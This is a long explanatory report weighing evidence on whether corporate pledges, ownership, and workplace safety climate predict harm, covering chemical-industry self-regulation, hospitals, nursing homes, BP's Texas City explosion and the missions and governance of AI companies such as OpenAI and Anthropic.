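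Dammann and Lawrence reply that this dispute does not affect their argument, because investors care about ESG scores and a signature helps predict them. That is a reasonable answer for an investor who has to choose shares by their scores, but it does not help someone who lives beside a chemical plant and wants to know whether it will leak. Violations are a better measure for that purpose, despite their faults, because they are recorded only when an inspector finds something wrong.

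The researchers also disagree about whether signing was a costly signal. Dammann and Lawrence think it was, because a chief executive who signs and then treats employees badly may be exposed as a hypocrite, and this is more likely to happen to someone who never meant to keep the promise. If so, signing meets Spence's condition. They accept that the signal is "fuzzy" and that some signatories may have been dishonest.

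Raghunandan and Rajgopal agree that the first signatories took a risk, since nobody knew how investors would react, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from looking responsible, so they may have been readier to take that risk. Later signatories could see that signing had done the first group no harm. The researchers found no difference in violations between these later signatories and their peers, but with only 40 such companies, they could easily have missed a real difference.

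Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that almost none of the chief executives who signed the statement had asked their boards for approval, which suggests that they did not expect to run their companies very differently. Newspapers criticised signatories that laid off staff during the pandemic. But the statement contains no targets or deadlines, so it is hard to prove that anyone has broken it. A chief executive accused of betraying employees by laying some off can reply that the layoffs saved the remaining jobs.

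Public shaming can change behaviour when the accusation is specific. Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which the US workplace safety agency named employers that had broken its rules. After a press release, other nearby workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. They had reason to fear similar publicity because inspectors could find a particular fault and publish it.

Some of what companies say does seem to predict how they behave. Sudheer Chava, Wendi Du and Baridhi Malakar found that companies whose managers discussed environmental topics more on calls with investors later released fewer toxic chemicals. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that such discussions are less likely to be public relations because managers are often answering analysts' questions. A company has less control over those questions than over its mission statement.

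### Responsible Care and pollution

The chemical industry's pledge has a longer record. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could lose its reputation because of an accident at a careless one.

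In 1989 the main US trade association for chemical makers responded by making its members join a programme called Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 recommended practices in areas such as pollution prevention, plant safety and emergency planning, but each company set its own targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper.

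Each year a member assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody from outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 US chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic releases that plants reported to the government and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then compared each plant's releases with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products. This adjustment matters because a large maker of artificial fibres will usually pollute more than a small bottler of industrial gas, however careful its managers are.

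Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. So were large companies and well-known ones, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants of the same kind.

King and Lenox then repeated the analysis with "fixed effects", comparing each company or plant with itself over time. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between members and non-members, such as unusually dirty equipment. Members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about concluding that membership did harm, though they were more confident that it had not helped.

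However, the second test was weak. It could detect an effect only at plants whose owners joined the programme late or left early, because the other plants' membership status never changed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that few plants changed status. They also criticise the data that King and Lenox used to track changes in a plant's size. Plants had to report their output as a ratio to the previous year's, but they did this inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

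The members' slower progress could also have an innocent explanation. King and Lenox note that members may have reported their pollution more fully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier at the start. If members were actually cleaner, they might already have made the cheap cuts and found further ones harder.

The published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), deals more directly with self-selection. It covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Whole companies joined Responsible Care, so the researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. If regulators make Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the promised work. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too, for a reason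 unrelated to conditions in Louisiana, so that plant's membership is a little like random assignment.

By this method, plants in the programme released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it. The average plant in the sample cut its pollution by 4% a year, so joining cancelled out more than three and a half years of average reductions.

The method assumes that pressure on one plant has no direct effect on another. The programme would look worse than it was if Dow paid for the work in New Jersey by putting off repairs in Louisiana, and better than it was if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana as well. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical tests did not rule out every such effect. In their working paper, which used a slightly smaller sample, pollution relative to plant size rose significantly in only some versions of the analysis.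 The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

Even so, the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. A trade association could have published an accurate chart of its members' falling emissions, but readers could not have learned from it that other companies were doing at least as well.

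### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two researchers got a more encouraging result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) followed 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers had to report by law.

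Members had 1.59 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But members tended to run larger and more hazardous plants, so the researchers tried two ways of estimating how many accidents members would have had without the programme.

The first method, matching, pairs member plants with non-member plants that look similar in traits such as size, industry and inspection history. The second again uses a reason for joining that should not affect accidents directly. Some companies released a large share of their toxic chemicals as air pollutants that a separate law required them to reduce, so joining a programme that promised less pollution cost them little extra. But the equipment they installed to clean exhaust gases should not have prevented falls or explosions inside the plant.

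*Serious accidents a year per 100 plants in Responsible Care*

| Method | With the programme | Estimate without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison with non-members | 1.59 | 1.12 | 0.47 more |
| Matching | 1.59 | 2.25 | 0.66 fewer |
| Unrelated reason for joining | 1.32 | 4.31 | 2.99 fewer |

The 69% fall in the last row would be remarkable. It would mean that members avoided nearly 240 serious accidents over the whole period, when they had only about 126. The matching estimate implies that they avoided about 50.

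There are good reasons to doubt the larger figure. Slides by the same researchers, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran), show that the result was significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%, and that the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The researchers also estimated the effect on a narrower group of accidents, those that involved a chemical process or broke a safety rule related to the codes. They estimated that without the programme, members would have had 6.70 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, but only 4.31 accidents of every kind. These estimates can't both be right, because the total includes the narrower group. The method is evidently too imprecise to show how large the effect was.

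Matching adjusts only for differences that appear in the data, so it could instead understate the programme's effect if members ran more dangerous processes than their matched partners. The programme seems likely to have reduced accidents modestly, but neither method can establish by how much.

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to have an outside body certify that they were following the programme. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010. They compared changes over time, as Hausman did with reactors, and found no significant effect of certification on the number or severity of accidents.

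This result counts against the view that an auditor is enough to make a pledge work, although serious accidents are so rare that a moderate benefit would be hard to detect. Members may also have already made the easiest safety improvements in the 1990s, so certification had less left to improve. An auditor who checks that a company has a safety procedure may not find out whether workers follow it on a night shift.

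### Why one pledge might reduce accidents but not pollution

Companies in Responsible Care promised to prevent accidents and reduce pollution, and the same chief executives signed the reports on both. The two results differed, which suggests that sincerity did not decide the outcome. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to who pays and who benefits.

An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, raises its insurance premiums and exposes it to lawsuits. The researchers put the average property damage from a serious chemical accident at $26 million. By the smaller of their estimates, the programme prevented 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants, which saved about $170,000 per plant each year. Even without counting lawsuits, a company that cared only about profit would therefore gain from extra precautions that cost less than that.

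Many of the improvements were also cheap. Managers could pay more attention to safety, inspect their own plants and correct mistakes. Workers had a strong reason to cooperate because they were the most likely to die. At regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies pressured those who had fallen behind.

Pollution was different on both counts. Reducing it often meant redesigning a process or buying expensive equipment. This mostly benefited neighbours who breathed the air, and the law did not limit several of the chemicals involved. A company that spent $1 million on cleaner exhaust might receive nothing for it, while a competitor that spent nothing could charge lower prices.

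In this case, a pledge worked better against accidents, which cost the company money, than against a side effect that mostly hurt others. This fits what happened when American reactors passed to new owners who had strong financial reasons to avoid shutdowns. It would also explain why a company could sincerely support all the codes but follow some much better than others.

The explanation is plausible, but these studies cannot confirm it. The estimates for accidents and pollution come from different statistical methods, and the accident result is less reliable. Two outcomes are also too few to show that cost was the deciding factor. A better test would compare many promises in the same pledge, sorted by how much each saved or cost the companies.

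Companies could also benefit from Responsible Care without becoming cleaner. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others in the industry after a major crisis, and less once companies had set up Responsible Care. People may have correctly concluded that other chemical plants had become safer, or the programme may only have reassured them. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of solving the underlying problem. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch do not have this option, because a better image would not restore fish stocks.

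### When companies keep their pledges

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the institute that American nuclear plant owners set up after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees, who studied both industries, thought the institute had done much to make accidents less likely. It had the same basic purpose as Responsible Care, but it sent inspectors to its members' plants and was backed by a government regulator that could close them, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and one of those times the regulator ordered a shutdown.

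A comparison of two industries proves little by itself, since nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested the role of inspection on a larger scale, using US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an Environmental Protection Agency policy, companies could receive lower penalties if they looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of the plants that committed to this self-policing later complied better with the law.

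Plants were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. Inspecting competitors makes it harder for a careless rival to gain an advantage by saving money on compliance. Plants with a history of breaking the rules were less likely to keep the commitment.

Plants followed through more often, though, when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that signs to escape a penalty gets what it wanted as soon as it signs, so it may be less interested in improving than one that volunteers. Short and Toffel concluded that regulators can make use of a company's own wish to behave well, but that self-policing cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

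As is usual in such research, nobody assigned inspections or pledges at random. Regulators choose which plants to watch, and the plants they watch closely may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The finding about past conduct does not establish causation, but it is still useful for prediction. An outsider who wants to know whether a company will keep a promise can check how well it obeyed the rules before making it.

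That finding also makes the membership of the other two schemes more worrying. Chemical companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be in Responsible Care, and the original signatories of the Business Roundtable's statement had more violations than their peers. If companies with poor records are more eager to make pledges and worse at keeping them, a voluntary scheme will attract many of the companies it is least able to change. Investors' pledges may have a similar weakness. Soohun Kim and Aaron Yoon found that fund managers who signed the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment did not change how they invested.

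### Advertised values and what employees see

Some companies publish values without joining any scheme. In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales read the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500 share index and found that 85% had a section on their culture or values. About 80% mentioned innovation, and 70% mentioned integrity or respect.

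The researchers found no link between the values a company advertised and its performance. Most large companies advertise integrity, so advertising it does little to distinguish one from another.

They then used surveys in which employees said how far they agreed with statements such as "Management's actions match its words". Companies performed better when employees considered their managers honest and ethical. Employees are harder to mislead than visitors to a website because they see whether a manager who praises honesty also punishes people who report mistakes.

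This study measured financial performance, so it does not show that companies with trusted managers are safer. It is also unclear whether trust improves performance or the reverse, since employees at a profitable company get raises and keep their jobs, which may make them think better of their managers. And companies that let a research firm survey their staff are probably more confident than most that the answers will be favorable.

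Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim measured companies' sense of purpose by how strongly employees agreed with statements such as "I feel good about the ways we contribute to the community". Companies with stronger agreement had better financial results in later years. John Graham and colleagues surveyed executives and found more ethical behaviour at companies whose everyday habits matched their stated values. The executives were judging their own companies, so some may have reported a match that their staff would not have recognised.

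## Does purpose count for more when built into ownership or daily practice?

A company can publish a mission statement without changing anything else. Purpose might matter more if it limits who can take the profits or affects what workers do when a job is behind schedule. Researchers have compared nonprofit and for-profit ownership mostly in health care, where both kinds of organisation do the same work. They have studied daily practice mostly by surveying workers in workplaces such as factories, mines and hospitals.

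### Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals

A nonprofit hospital can earn more than it spends, but it cannot pay the difference to owners. In 2002 P. J. Devereaux and colleagues combined 14 studies comparing deaths at for-profit and nonprofit hospitals in the United States. They found that patients at for-profit hospitals had a 2% higher risk of death, with a plausible range from 0.3% to 3.8%, according to *Does Ownership Matter?*, an overview of research reviews. If 50 in every 1,000 patients die at nonprofit hospitals, about 51 would die at comparable for-profit ones.

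Devereaux and colleagues found a larger gap at dialysis centres, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Across eight studies, patients at for-profit centres had a 9% higher risk of death.

Nobody assigned these patients to hospitals or dialysis centres at random, so different owners may have treated different kinds of patients. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* shows how much this can matter by comparing how often about 366,000 patients at for-profit dialysis centres and 34,000 at nonprofit ones were hospitalized.

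| Differences allowed for | Hospital admissions at nonprofit centres, compared with for-profit ones |
|---|---|
| None | 5% fewer |
| Age, race, sex and time on dialysis | 4% fewer |
| The above, plus region and how long the owner had run the centre | 2% fewer |
| All of the above, plus specialist kidney care before dialysis | No difference |

Patients who see a kidney specialist early probably start dialysis in better health, and a dialysis centre should not get credit for that. The last row leaves out almost a third of the patients because their records were incomplete, which may have affected the result. But *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities*, which followed patients who started treatment between 1998 and 2003, also found similar death rates under both kinds of owner. The 9% gap may have come from differences between the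 patients, or disappeared as treatment changed.

*Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a recent study of American heart attack patients, reports that 6.26% of patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals, compared with 6.53% at nonprofit ones. However, patients from for-profit hospitals were more likely to need another unplanned stay within 30 days. Nonprofit status alone is therefore a very weak predictor of how safe a hospital is.

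### Nursing homes

Ownership seems to matter more in nursing homes. In 2009 Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies that compared nonprofit and for-profit homes. All the statistically significant results favoured nonprofits in 40 of the studies and for-profits in three. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* summarises the pooled results, in which nonprofit homes had 11% more staff or better-qualified staff, and about 9% fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that people develop when nobody helps them change position. Nonprofits also did better on government inspections and used physical restraints less, but those two differences could have been due to chance.

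Price may explain part of the gap. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, used official audits of all 10,168 German homes. For-profit homes provided lower quality in five of six categories but charged about 10% less. A nonprofit that charged 10% less might have had to cut staff too. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference in quality between nonprofit and for-profit homes in Sweden.

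Even deaths can be a misleading measure. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes an Illinois study that found 3% lower mortality in for-profit homes than in government and nonprofit ones. The researchers counted only deaths inside the homes, and for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital.

### Private equity

A private equity firm buys companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, and usually aims to sell them at a profit within several years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. They examined short stays, typically for rehabilitation after hospital treatment, and counted deaths during the stay or in the following 90 days.

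A simple comparison of changes over time suggested that a purchase raised deaths by about 2%. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients after the purchase, which would have hidden some of the harm. The researchers therefore used distance to predict who would enter a private equity home, because people tend to choose a home nearby and distance has little to do with a patient's health. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had taken a similar approach to membership of Responsible Care. By this method, going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by 11%. If 150 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that means 16 or 17 more deaths.

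Gupta and colleagues also found that nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase. The homes' interest payments more than tripled. Homes also hired more registered nurses, whose work is more medical. The harm fell mostly on lower-risk patients, and the sickest seem to have fared no worse.

The researchers could not fully account for how private equity firms choose which homes to buy, and other studies have found less harm. One study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence that quality fell. Another found that private equity owners increased nursing where homes faced strong competition and cut it elsewhere. In 2023, Alexander Borsa and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of private equity across health care and found that it usually raised costs to patients or insurers and had mixed to harmful effects on quality. Too few studies examined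 patients' health to support a firm conclusion.

Gupta and colleagues compared only for-profit homes, so the difference in deaths cannot be due to some homes being for-profit and others charitable. They attribute it to the strong pressure on private equity owners to make money quickly, in a business where patients cannot easily judge the care and the government pays about 75% of the bill. Hausman found no decline in safety at the American reactors that changed owners, perhaps because shutdowns cost those owners money, while a nursing home may earn much the same from a patient it neglects.

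### Public benefit corporations

A *public benefit corporation* is a US for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against the shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. This form restricts a company less than nonprofit status does, because the company can pay profits to shareholders.

The law gives outsiders little power to enforce the public benefit. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, a public benefit corporation must report on its progress to shareholders at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report or have it independently checked. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance the interests of shareholders and the public, so living beside the company's factory does not give someone the right to sue on those grounds.

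Evidence about how these companies behave is thin. Many other states have a similar form, the benefit corporation, and usually require it to publish an annual report. In the form's early years, the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray looked for these reports and found that fewer than one company in ten had complied. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that venture capital funds had invested in hundreds of public benefit corporations by 2019, so the form evidently does not deter investors who want high returns.

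No published study appears to have compared the accident records of public benefit corporations with those of similar ordinary companies. Such a study would be difficult because few public benefit corporations are large and most are young. It would also be hard to credit the law with any better record, since companies that already cared more about safety might be more likely to choose that legal form.

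### Asking workers what comes first

Factory workers learn which safety rules their managers will let them break. *Safety climate* is the degree to which workers believe their organisation puts safety first in practice. Zohar and Luria (2005) distinguish the policies that managers formally declare from those they follow, and treat the latter as the evidence of an organisation's true priorities.

Researchers measure safety climate by asking workers how strongly they agree with statements, for example that their supervisor insists on the safety rules even when work is running late. They then average the answers across a crew or plant to get its score. A crew or plant should score low if its manager praises safety in speeches but punishes workers for stopping the production line.

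*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many such surveys. Across 421 groups of workers, the correlation between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries was −0.39, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect link, with accidents falling as climate improves. The correlation between individual workers' views of the climate and their own accidents was only −0.14. One person's injury depends a lot on luck, which partly averages out over a group.

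Christian and colleagues found a stronger group correlation when injury figures came from official and medical records (−0.42) than when they came from workers' own reports (−0.21). This is the opposite of what we would expect if the link arose because unhappy workers both complain about their managers and report more injuries.

### Which comes first, the climate or the injury?

A crew will probably give its managers a worse safety score after someone loses a finger. Many studies compared safety survey scores with injuries from the preceding months, so they may have measured how accidents affect opinions.

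*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that surveyed a group's safety climate before the injuries occurred from studies that surveyed it afterwards. The correlation between climate and injuries was −0.24 when the survey came first, based on 11 samples with about 450 groups, and −0.29 when the injuries came first, based on 10 samples with 251 groups. Climate predicted later injuries, but injuries predicted later climate at least as well. An earlier review by Sharon Clarke found a stronger link when the survey came first, but it mixed results for individuals and groups.

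Surveying workers before counting their injuries does not prove that a good safety climate prevents injuries. Roofers face more danger than office workers every year, so they may have more injuries both before and after any survey and rate their employer's safety lower. The figures are still useful for predicting injuries, whatever the cause.

The −0.24 includes a correction for imprecise surveys. Real surveys are imprecise, so the uncorrected figure of −0.22 better reflects how much a reader can learn from one. Suppose 200 workplaces take a survey, and scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve. About 57 of the 100 workplaces with below-median scores will later have above-median injury rates, compared with 43 of the 100 with above-median scores. A high score therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 as evidence of a below-median injury rate. That is helpful, but climate accounts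 for only about 5% of the variation in injuries.

Workers' view of managers' commitment to safety predicted later injuries somewhat better than the overall score did. The correlation was −0.27 before correction, which gives a split of about 59 to 41, and −0.30 after it. By contrast, Christian and colleagues found no reliable link between accidents and how much individual workers knew about safety, though they had data on only 461 people.

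The prediction weakened the longer researchers followed workplaces, perhaps because managers and equipment changed. For injuries serious enough that US employers must record them, Beus and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.08, but they had data from 50 groups, too few to show whether the link is really weaker for these injuries.

Later work broadly supports the importance of safety climate. In 2011, Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues combined 203 samples with more than 186,000 workers. Among the features of a job that help people work safely, a supportive environment, which included safety climate, was most consistently linked with safety.

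### Texas City

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. At 1:04 pm the control system showed a level of about 8 feet, but the real level was 158 feet. Liquid then shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off safely, and exploded at 1:20 pm. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers close to the stack, and injured 180.

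BP's stated goal was "no accidents, no harm to people". According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB)'s *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries, a common measure of safety, and this misled BP about the risk of an explosion. But 23 people had died there in the 30 years before the explosion, mostly before BP took over in 1999.

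Injury rates mainly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Explosions result from failures in what engineers call *process safety*, such as corroded pipes, faulty level gauges, broken alarms and overfilled tanks. Handrails and hard hats reduce the first kind of harm but don't prevent these failures. The federal workplace safety agency also relied on injury rates. According to CBS News, it concentrated on sites where they were high and had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

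At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. One member, Admiral Frank Bowman, had run the naval reactor programme that Rickover built. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries and concluded that the company had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign of good process safety. BP had improved personal safety but had not made clear to managers and workers what it expected of them on process safety.

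The panel did not find enough evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs. But it found that head office had launched so many well-intentioned programmes that they overloaded refinery staff and may have made process safety worse.

The five refineries had the same owner and the same stated goal, but the panel found large differences between them. Managers and workers trusted each other and talked openly at Cherry Point, in Washington state, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. The panel did its work in 2006, after the explosion, which might have damaged trust at Texas City but cannot as easily explain the lack of trust at Toledo and Whiting. The panel also found that all five refineries, including Cherry Point, tolerated serious departures from safe practice.

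Workers at Texas City also gave warning before the explosion. The refinery's manager had hired a consultancy, Telos, to survey and interview staff, and its January 2005 report described an exceptional fear of catastrophe among them. But nobody knows how many other refineries had equally frightened workers and no disaster.

A record free of explosions would not have been much more informative than a low injury rate. Suppose a careful refinery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. The careful refinery has a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the careless one has a 90% chance. Ten years without a disaster are only about 1.1 times as likely at the careful refinery, so they are weak evidence of care, even though the careless refinery is ten times as dangerous.

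### How strongly each feature predicted harm

| What an outsider learns | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital is for-profit, not nonprofit | Patients' deaths | 2% higher |
| A nursing home is for-profit, not nonprofit | Pressure ulcers | About 10% higher |
| A for-profit nursing home belongs to private equity | Patients' deaths | 2% or 11% higher, depending on the method |
| A workplace has a below-median safety climate | Chance of above-median injuries later | 57%, compared with 43% |
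| Workers rate managers' commitment to safety below the median | Chance of above-median injuries later | 59%, compared with 41% |

The first three rows compare average risks to patients and the last two compare whole workplaces, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. But the ownership results depend heavily on the industry and on which patients each owner treats, while the survey results come from many kinds of work. A good climate score is also evidence of better safety, whereas companies that signed the Business Roundtable's statement had more violations.

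Outsiders may find it hard to assess a company's safety climate, because companies rarely publish the surveys that measure it. If regulators judged companies by their scores, managers would have a reason to pressure workers to give high ones. An anonymous survey run by an independent body would be harder to manipulate.

For rare disasters, it may be better to check the specific precautions meant to prevent them. The Baker panel found that BP's systems did not ensure that its refineries inspected equipment, maintained critical alarms and investigated near misses on time. An inspector can count overdue checks long before an accident, but only a comparison of many refineries would show how well that count predicts disasters.

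## Have AI companies acted on their missions, and do their systems test safer for it?

Outsiders rarely see an AI company's staff surveys or its list of overdue safety checks, but they can compare its mission with its public decisions, check which promises it kept, and see how its systems behave in tests that other people run. This evidence covers only a few years and a handful of companies, which is too little to estimate a rate of harm but enough to see whether companies with similar missions behave alike.

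### Five missions

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, says its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic, which makes Claude, adopted the legal purpose "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque calls these aspirations "remarkably similar" (Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*).

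Meta's mission is to build the future of human connection and the technology for it. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg added the aim of giving everyone a "personal superintelligence". xAI's mission is to understand the universe. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and it has since become part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Of the missions in this group, xAI's is the least about helping people, but the contrast is weak because Musk has argued that an AI curious about the universe would want to preserve humanity, since people are more interesting than empty planets.

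The wording of their missions cannot explain any difference in conduct between Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The wording might still matter over time, if a company changes its mission and then its behaviour.

### How OpenAI's mission and structure changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. American nonprofits describe their mission in yearly tax filings, so outsiders can follow the changes. In its filing for 2016, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to share its plans and capabilities openly. By its filing for 2018, it had dropped the promise of openness. In its filings for 2022 and 2023, its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", still without the need for a financial return. In its filing for 2024, OpenAI left out both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gave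 its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

The removal of "safely" is weak evidence for critics' view that OpenAI cared less about safety, because the new wording closely follows the charter OpenAI published in 2018, which has a section on safety. "Safely" had described the benefits in only two years' filings. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more informative, because OpenAI's structure had changed in the same direction.

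That change began in 2019, when OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion and received privileged access to OpenAI's language models, and that some researchers who disliked the changes left to form Anthropic. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, noted that the size of the cap was not transparent.

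OpenAI also promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Keeping this promise would require a large sacrifice. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met the conditions, while competing with that rival for customers and staff.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation and release it from the nonprofit's control. Its leaders said they needed the change to raise more money. Former employees, Nobel laureates and legal scholars were among those who signed an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the conversion. Both officials had power over it because the law protects a charity's assets.

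OpenAI completed a different version of the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The deal removed the caps on investors' returns. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the two attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

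These terms are stricter than the balancing that the law requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation. OpenAI's leaders stated the same purpose in December 2024 and October 2025. The nonprofit kept control in the final version because people outside the company pressed officials who could block the deal, and those officials insisted on protections.

Musk helped found OpenAI, donated tens of millions of dollars to it and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued to enforce its original purpose, arguing that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. By then he was also running a competitor, xAI. According to CNBC, xAI gave up its own status as a public benefit corporation within months of his first lawsuit.

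In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found against Musk because he had sued too late. It did not have to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so the verdict leaves that question open. The case shows how hard it is for a donor to hold a company to its purpose. *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (Tallarita, 2024) drew the same lesson when the suit was new, and warned policymakers that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake.

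### Did the legal structure matter?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have similar missions but different legal forms. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust whose members have no financial stake and can choose some of its directors. Lévesque uses these differences, and the changes at OpenAI, to ask whether structure has affected what the companies do.

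The answer is mostly no. Lévesque concludes that the companies all "ultimately move to the beat of the market", choosing money when it conflicts with their mission. They do so because advanced AI requires so much capital. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025 and, according to its securities filing, still made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026. A company in that position needs investors to keep believing in its growth, whatever its founding purpose.

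The AI Now Institute, which published the study, is a longstanding critic of the industry. *A Roadmap for Action*, also from the institute, urges campaigners to target how AI companies work against "the interests of everyday people". Lévesque could still be right, but the institute is likely to publish this conclusion more readily than the opposite one. The comparison is also limited because all three companies were racing to build the same expensive product, so their records cannot show how a laboratory with a protective structure and no need for outside money would behave.

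*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests the structures might fail for a different reason. AI companies designed them to weaken shareholders, but in a private company, other groups may threaten the mission more. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 fits this view. The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

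The board still had the legal power to refuse to reinstate Altman, but it might then have been in charge of a company with almost no employees. Wikipedia's volunteers had also threatened to leave, in 2002, to keep adverts off the site. Their departure would have protected the site's purpose, whereas OpenAI's employees held shares whose value depended on the company's growth. But it is unclear whether safety was at stake at OpenAI, because the board never publicly explained what Altman had been less than candid about.

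### Promises to pause

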